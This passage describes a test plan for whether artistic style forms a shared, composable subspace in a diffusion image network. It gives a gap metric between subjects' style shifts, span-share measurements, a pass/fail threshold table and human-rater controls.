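For each subject and seed, the tester generates a picture in a random style and adds noise at the three levels, which makes 720 noisy pictures. The tester then runs the network on each noisy picture with prompts for the pictured subject in all 12 styles, rewordings of those 12 prompts, prompts for one other subject in all 12 styles, and prompts for the remaining ten subjects in a single style. That is 46 runs per noisy picture and 33,120 in total, about as many as generating 331 ordinary pictures with 50 guided steps each.

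For subject A and style i, let D_A(i) be the prediction for that prompt minus the average over all 12 styles of A. The gap between subjects A and B is

gap = Σ |D_A(i) − D_B(i)|² / Σ [|D_A(i)|² + |D_B(i)|²],

with both sums over the styles. It is 0 if the two subjects have identical style shifts and 1 if the shifts are unrelated. If they all have the same length, the gap equals 1 minus their average cosine, so a gap of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

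The style shifts of subject B span at most 11 dimensions. The second measurement is the share of the squared length of subject A's style shifts that lies inside this span. For comparison, the program also computes the share that lies inside the 11-dimensional span of the differences between subjects.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shifts across subjects | Gap of at most 0.1 | Gap above 0.5 |
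| Style span of one subject applied to another | At least 80% inside | Under 50%, or no better than the span of subject differences |
| Edited pictures of the four reserved subjects | Raters recognize style and subject within 5 points of direct prompts for each alone | Either falls by more than 15 points |
| Five grades of brushstroke thickness | At least 80% of each middle grade's shift inside the span from another subject | Under 50% |
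| Untrained copy of the network | Trained network at least 30 points better on the share inside the span | No difference |

If rewording alone produces a gap above 0.1, the prompts are too imprecise and the first test does not count. The raters judge style and subject separately because the projection error affects only one of them. They also see pictures from two other methods: an edit of the same length in a random 11-dimensional subspace, and a switch from the subject prompt to the full prompt after 20% of the steps. If switching prompts works as well as the edit in the concept's subspace, the subspace may still be real, but the pictures are not evidence for it.

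The thresholds are judgment calls, so the tester has to fix them in advance. Otherwise, a gap of 0.3 could be counted as a success or a failure, whichever is convenient. The tester should also report results separately for each subject and noise level, since 20 seeds of the same cat are not 20 independent tests of the hypothesis. If the span carries over to new subjects but the shifts differ in length, style has a shared subspace but is not composable, and an edit would need a reference prompt with the same subject. If both tests pass at t = 0.8 and fail at t = 0.2, the claim holds for layout and broad colour but not for brushwork. If the middle grades of thickness stay inside the span but have a ρ above 0.4, the tester should drop the claim that thickness is a single direction but keep the claim that it is a subspace.
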